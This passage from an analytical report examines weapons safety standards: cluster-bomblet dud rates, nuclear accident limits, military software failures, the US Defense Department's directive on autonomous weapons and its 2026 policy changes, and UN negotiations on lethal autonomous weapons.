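The Lebanese sites may be worse than average, because they entered the study only after someone had reported duds there. Norwegian People's Aid, one of the organisations behind the study, also opposes cluster munitions. However, King and colleagues left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the figures. At another site, searchers found at least 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. Each shell carries 49 bomblets, so at a 1% failure rate about 40 shells would have had to hit that area, and there was no sign that they had. The choice of sites could explain part of the tenfold gap between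 failure rates in tests and in war, but probably not most of it.

The Norwegian tests looked so good because the testers fired at flat, hard gravel, on which the main fuze almost always works, so the self-destruct device was rarely needed. Of 9,408 bomblets, 95 never armed themselves, so neither fuze could work. Only 35 of the rest failed to explode on impact. The self-destruct device worked in 26 of those cases, a success rate of 74%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 88%.

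The overall failure rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *f* × *s*,

where *u* is the share of bomblets that never arm, *f* is the share of armed bomblets whose main fuze fails, and *s* is the share of self-destruct devices that fail when needed. The Norwegian results were *u* = 1.01%, *f* = 0.38% and *s* = 26%, which gives 1.11%. If the same bomblets fell on soft ground and the main fuze failed 20% of the time (an invented figure), the overall failure rate would be about 6%. The self-destruct device would be no worse than before, but its weakness would finally matter.

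Most of the ground in Lebanon was hard, so soft ground can't explain all the duds there. About half of them had never armed. If 10% of the bomblets failed, then about 5% never armed, roughly five times the share in the Norwegian tests. Many had been damaged when they were thrown out of the spinning shell or hit other bomblets. In the tests, the failure rate rose to 1.47% when the gunners used their largest propellant charge, which makes the shell spin faster. Some armies' guns can use an even larger charge. Tests also tend to leave out bad weather, poor storage and frightened gun crews.

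A person who supervises an accurate autonomous weapon is hard to test for the same reason. The weapon makes few mistakes, so the person has few to catch unless testers add some on purpose.

A standard can also become easier to meet if someone redefines failure. Norwegian People's Aid gives an example in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets don't explode, a failure rate of 7%. If only 35 of the duds are armed, a manufacturer can report a "dangerous dud rate" of 0.7%. But rough handling can arm a dud, so the other 315 aren't safe. Even without redefinition, official figures can vary widely. Human Rights Watch (2006) found American government failure rates of 5%, 16% and 23% for the M77 bomblet.

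Norway had suspended its use of cluster munitions in 2006 until it could test them further, according to Human Rights Watch. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the study of the M85 then informed the negotiations for a treaty banning cluster munitions, which countries agreed in 2008 without exempting self-destructing bomblets. France withdrew its own self-destructing model from service when it signed the treaty, according to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009).

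Lithuania has since left the treaty, citing better safety mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) replies that no newer bomblet meaningfully changes the findings about the M85. A limit on the failure rate also doesn't cap the number of duds. According to the notice, even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 in southern Lebanon, where Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types.

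### One in a billion

American nuclear weapons are the strongest case of central standards and control. Early bombs were fairly safe in storage because their nuclear cores were kept elsewhere. Crawford (2023) describes vaults with bank-style doors and mechanical locks that enforced a two-person rule. Later weapons were sealed with the core inside, so designers had to build the protection into the weapon itself.

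American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in January 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. Both crashes scattered plutonium, but neither caused a nuclear explosion. Two months after the second crash, the Pentagon issued safety limits for the whole stockpile. In normal conditions, a weapon was to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating by accident during its lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit was one in a million. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* gives the same limits for today's weapons.

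Nobody can run billions of trials with nuclear weapons, so engineers try to meet the limits by design. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators, and the arming signal has a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A fire hot enough to destroy the barriers should already have destroyed some other part without which the weapon can't explode.

The numbers depend on these protections failing independently. Suppose two safety devices each fail in 1 of every 1,000 accidents. If their failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. If just 1% of each device's failures come from a shared cause, both fail in about one accident in 90,000, which is far above the limit.

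No American nuclear weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but this impressive record can't confirm that the weapons meet the limits. Even 50 crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion would show only that the risk of one in each accident was below about 6%. Evidence for a risk as low as one in a million has to come from the engineering.

The Department of Defense sets the standards' numerical limits, and the Department of Energy applies them when it designs weapons. Safety groups then check each weapon system against four broader standards, according to a Department of Defense manual. These bodies all belong to one government, but the designers don't set their own limits.

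Older weapons were slow to meet modern safety criteria. More than 20 years after the Pentagon issued the limits, most of the stockpile still needed to be modified or retired, according to *Nuclear weapon safety*. For some weapons, there wasn't enough data for a credible safety analysis. The government had the authority to withdraw these weapons, but evidently considered it more important to keep them in service.

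Many nuclear weapons have coded locks, known as permissive action links, which guard against unauthorised use rather than accidents. They prevent a thief or a rebellious officer from arming the weapon, but they don't restrain a leader who has the codes. An army could put similar locks on autonomous weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, but the locks wouldn't affect which targets the weapons chose after launch.

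Bombs that are locked and meet every safety limit can still kill millions of people if a false alarm leads to their use. In 1979, American warning computers showed a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, attributes the alert partly to a coincidence: data from a training tape entered the system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed.

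### Software that users see too late

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that many military accidents begin years before a system is used, when officials order software and contractors write it. He thinks researchers start looking for the causes too late. Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory mostly concern what happens once an organisation is using a system.

Armed forces often buy software by the "waterfall" method. Officials fix the requirements, and contractors then design, write and test the software in that order. Users may not get to try it until near the end, when changes are difficult and expensive. With an iterative method, users try early versions and developers keep revising them.

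Ding describes three ways the waterfall method can cause accidents. It can produce confusing displays, hide problems that users would have noticed, and leave known problems unfixed because it is too late to change the design. His introductory example is a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's clock became less accurate the longer it ran without a restart. Engineers knew about this and had written a correction, but didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system that long.

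He then examines four cases in detail, using declassified documents, archived discussions and interviews. He compares what happened in each with what the three theories would predict. A fault that was already known and that more training couldn't have solved would be good evidence for his own theory.

The important decisions in the *Vincennes* case date from the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company developing Aegis, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so crews had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, if necessary on a scratch pad. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Sea tests of Aegis also let crews guess when a threat would appear and from which direction. An arrow on the screen might have saved the airliner, but if the crew was looking up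 the wrong track number, the arrow would have shown the movement of a different aircraft.

Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, operational tests had shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or covered it in the operators' training, and a Patriot unit then made that mistake and shot down a British Tornado.

The third case is the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of a tanker in 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The crew had become confused about which station was controlling the ship, and the steering and thrust controls were on touch screens. When the Navy modernised the system, it did not consult its own experts on how people use machines. In a Navy survey after the accident, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

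In Ding's fourth case, which went well, the US Air Force used software from its own development team, Kessel Run, to schedule flights out of Kabul in August 2021. The software began to fail when there were more flights than it could handle. The team repaired it within 12 hours, with help from people who were in contact with its users. The airlift evacuated more than 120,000 people.

This is good evidence that poor communication with users can contribute to accidents, but weaker evidence about how much it raises the risk. Ding doesn't count the systems that contractors developed by the waterfall method and that never had a serious accident. His only case of iterative development is a single operation, and he acknowledges that a scheduling error is less dangerous than a missile launch. All four cases are American.

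The history of Aegis is a problem for the idea that central standards make weapons safer. Its developers had to follow a US Department of Defense software standard, 1679A, that relied on the waterfall method and limited how far designers and users could revise the requirements together. They could comply with the standard and still produce a display that confused people in combat. In Afghanistan, too, orders to protect civilians worked better when they addressed what was actually causing casualties.

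A better standard might limit how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, while letting developers change the display whenever users find a problem. But Ding accepts that continual revision may not be the best approach for nuclear command systems, where a new fault could be catastrophic.

### When standards work

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which went 40 years without losing a certified submarine, has probably been more successful than any of these standards. A certificate is useful if it depends on something inspectors can measure and the Navy will keep uncertified submarines in port.

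The M85's failure rate could be measured, but the tests were unrealistic. Its reputation suffered only after people who had neither made nor fired it counted duds in Lebanon. Their findings mattered because governments could then withdraw the weapon. No one has checked the mine protocol in a comparable way, so we don't know whether its limits work well or hardly at all.

Withdrawing a weapon is easiest in peacetime. Norway could suspend its bomblets without losing a battle, but a country under attack may want even a bad weapon. Ukraine accepted older American bomblets that fail at least 20% of the time, according to an estimate in Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*. An authority with the formal power to withdraw a weapon may therefore find it very hard to use that power during a war.

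An army could apply these lessons to autonomous weapons by setting a maximum rate of attacks on wrong targets. Testers who neither sell nor command the weapons could try them against decoys and among simulated civilians, and investigators could compare the results with what happens in battle. That comparison would be harder than it was for the M85, whose duds stayed on the ground until somebody found them, because investigators can't tell from a body in a ruined house whether the weapon chose the wrong target.

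## The rules that now apply, and who applies them

No government seems to have published a maximum rate at which its autonomous weapons may attack the wrong target. The closest thing to a common safety standard is the American directive on autonomy in weapons, which binds all US armed forces. Much less is public about other countries' rules, and no treaty deals specifically with these weapons.

### What the American directive requires

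The US Department of Defense directive sets requirements for how the services design and test autonomous weapons, but it doesn't ban any kind. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the machine will take and which the operator has to take. A display that met this requirement might have warned the Patriot officer in 2003 that readying the launchers would also fire them.

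Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. The service that owns a weapon must watch for battlefield changes that require new tests. On paper, these rules address both brittleness and repairs that introduce new faults.

The directive contains no failure rates. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, and the risk of unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels". One official oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't include them.

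One reason to avoid a single number is that a mistake by a drone that hunts people usually matters more than a mistake by a gun that shoots at missiles. The directive requires more convincing tests where a mistake would do more harm, but without a number for each weapon, officials can call almost any result acceptable. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Hawley found that an equally vague requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on American air defences.

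### Which weapons get a senior review

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

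The table applies the directive's rules to some examples.

| Weapon proposed today | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that attacks a radar its crew has chosen, like the HARM | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles, like Phalanx | No | Supervised local defences against objects are exempt |
| Supervised gun that defends a base by shooting at people | Yes | That exemption covers only attacks on objects |
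| Drone that searches for radars and attacks them, like the Harpy | Yes | It chooses its own targets and isn't a local defence |
| Landmine | No | The directive doesn't apply to mines |

A Patriot defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt too, because it attacks missiles and aircraft, even though the aircraft may be carrying people. The exemption makes sense for defences that have only seconds to react, but it covers the type of weapon that shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The services must still test exempt weapons, and the department requires a record of why each one is exempt.

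The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the separate duty to test still applies. A legislative provision collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Software updates could make this rule hard to apply. Hindustan Times reports that one of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets has switched between two companies' autonomy software mid-flight, and that the Air Force can load new tactics without altering the aircraft. The Air Force describes the first two jets it received as semi-autonomous, which would exempt them from senior review if they have no autonomous mode. An update that let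 them choose their own targets would normally require that review. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

### Has the review ever stopped a weapon?

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver.

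The review might still have had an effect, because companies could have avoided it by designing weapons to attack only with an operator's approval. If they often did so, the rule made weapons less autonomous without officials ever having to apply it.

The department has since said even less. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review, according to Human Rights Watch. DefenseScoop (2023) received a similar answer that September. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons have been approved or rejected, or whether officials have ever demanded a safer design. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme is easier to judge because submarine losses are public.

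### The push for speed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No updated version seems to be public, but one may exist, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines robustness to include working outside the intended conditions. If the Pentagon enforced that definition, it would directly address brittleness. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These methods may be classified, so outsiders may not be able to judge how demanding they are.

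Another clause requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly, without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from switching off a fleet in the middle of a war. But a company that found a dangerous fault would also need approval before sending out a significant repair.

Suppliers have also had a say in how the forces use their products. Liang reports that in January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. If suppliers can't object, the Pentagon loses a check from people outside its chain of command, although there is a good argument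 that elected governments rather than companies should decide how the forces use AI.

In October, the Pentagon also told its staff to approve weapons against drones more quickly. Officials are to treat delay as an operational risk, according to the official release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Anyone who refuses a request to use such a weapon must explain why in writing. If officials haven't acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. A service won't repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a significant change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance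 in November.

Slow approval can kill people too, because drones may attack a base while it waits for a way to shoot them down. Reusing good test results also saves time without making anyone less safe. But these rules put more pressure on officials inclined to refuse approval than on those inclined to grant it. Thirty days is also too short to produce much new evidence. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 100 error-free trials a day for all 30 days.

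Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they defend bases against objects. The ordinary safety and legal reviews therefore matter more for them than for a weapon that three senior officials will examine.

### One headquarters for drones

The Pentagon is also bringing its drone programmes together. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the department's leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would combine the services' scattered drone efforts. It should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan needs legislation, though the officials in charge say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't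 act.

A single command could make it easier to enforce a common standard, spread a fix to every unit, and notice when two services have had the same accident. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and it doesn't mention safety. A command judged by how many drones it fields has an incentive to find its own drones acceptable, so it matters who else checks them.

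One such check is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them. Under the directive, the office sets standards for realistic tests and decides what data the services must collect once a weapon is in use. It also approves the test plans for major programmes. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If enacted, the cut would come as the number of weapons to test is growing.

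In June, a Senate committee approved a bill that would give the same office more to do. It would write the directive's review process into law, so a defense secretary couldn't abolish it alone. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to stop an attack, and would have to record how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

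The database may be the most useful part of the bill for judging how safe these weapons are. A record of near misses could show how often human supervision works, especially if it also included how often each weapon was used. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law.

### Russia, China and Ukraine

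Most of what is known about Russian and Chinese practice concerns equipment. Russia has fitted several weapons with cheap consumer computers that run software for recognising a single class of object. According to Hindustan Times, Ukrainian intelligence says it has found such computers in the V2U drone, a version of the Shahed drone and a cruise missile. Having the same computer doesn't show that the weapons run the same software or have passed a common test.

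The code in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, whereas the American directive requires protection against tampering. Russia may have such a rule and ignore it for cheap drones, or it may not have one.

In January, Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones. A Chinese researcher said they could plan their own routes when an enemy jammed their signals. Nobody has independently verified this, and planning a route isn't the same as choosing a target. The broadcast also gives no information about how China tests such weapons or who approves them.

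Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides when to use AI guidance. Its September test of guided drones measured only hits. A central office that also tested for attacks on the wrong targets would have to check designs from more than 200 companies.

Hindustan Times reports that the two main international export control agreements, one on missile technology and the other on conventional arms, don't cover autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

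### Repairs at headquarters and repairs at the front

An army with many suppliers could let each unit choose its own drones and have their software changed. The army would lose some of the benefits of a common standard, but its units could adapt faster, which matters when the enemy keeps changing its jamming and decoys.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 20 units that each fly 50 drones a day. The enemy introduces a decoy that makes the drones attack the wrong target on one flight in 100. If headquarters takes 30 days to write, test and distribute a repair, the drones will make about 300 wrong attacks. If each unit instead repairs its own drones within three days of its first mistake, it will make about 2.5 wrong attacks, for a total of about 50. If the first unit to notice the problem warns the others at once, the total falls to about 30.

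The quick repairs would get less testing. If a repair introduces a fault that appears on 1% of flights, a unit that tests it on 20 flights has an 82% chance of missing the fault, compared with 5% for a central office that tests it on 300. The faster repair could still be worth the risk, because a unit that introduces a fault harms only its own missions and can fix it within days of noticing it.

A fault gets fixed only if somebody notices it. A crew soon learns that jamming has made its drones miss, but may never learn that a drone hit a family instead of a group of soldiers. Units left to themselves will therefore probably fix the faults that make them miss targets much sooner than the faults that kill civilians.

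An army could get some of both advantages by dividing the work. Units could change navigation or radio settings themselves, while any change to how a drone recognises targets would have to pass a central test whose scenarios include civilians. This wouldn't work perfectly, since a navigation fault can also send a drone into an apartment building.

### What experts agreed in September

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and also produced the mines protocol. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's task is to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind.

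On 5 September 2026, the parties agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that the text also sets out what limits should apply and was still unpublished in late October.

Last-minute changes may have removed the provisions that matter most for accidents. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised a draft under discussion as the session ended because it included measures to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to reduce bias. According to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarises a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats then had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed, along with a requirement for a person to check certain targets that AI had identified. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks,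 and only the agreed text could confirm their account.

If the report is right, the United States opposed an international requirement similar to its own policy, since the directive lists reliability among its principles for military AI. It might accept a rule that it can interpret and waive itself, but not one that other governments could accuse it of breaking. Losing the requirement may also matter less than it seems, because without a specified failure rate or a required test, a government could call almost any weapon "reliable".

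### What the November conference decided

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. According to Anews, it gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The work should finish by 2028, but it may produce only guidelines.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, which drew on Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties as ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. That is a majority, but the rules require consensus.

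The United States argues that international humanitarian law already provides a framework, so guidelines would be enough, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in September. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians whatever the weapon, but it doesn't set a test that a weapon's software must pass. Russia's mission didn't comment to Reuters on its reasons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its working paper for the September session also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A petrol station is not military by nature, even if an army fills its trucks there, so this rule would have forbidden the attack in Zaporizhzhia however well the drone flew.

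Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They wouldn't need American or Russian consent, but the treaty wouldn't bind either country unless it joined. China, Russia, Israel and the United States also declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

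Compliance with any treaty would also be hard to check, because semi-autonomous and autonomous drones can look identical, and investigators may have to recover the software from wreckage to tell them apart. Tamper protection makes a drone harder to hijack, but it would also make it harder for investigators to find out what the drone was looking for.
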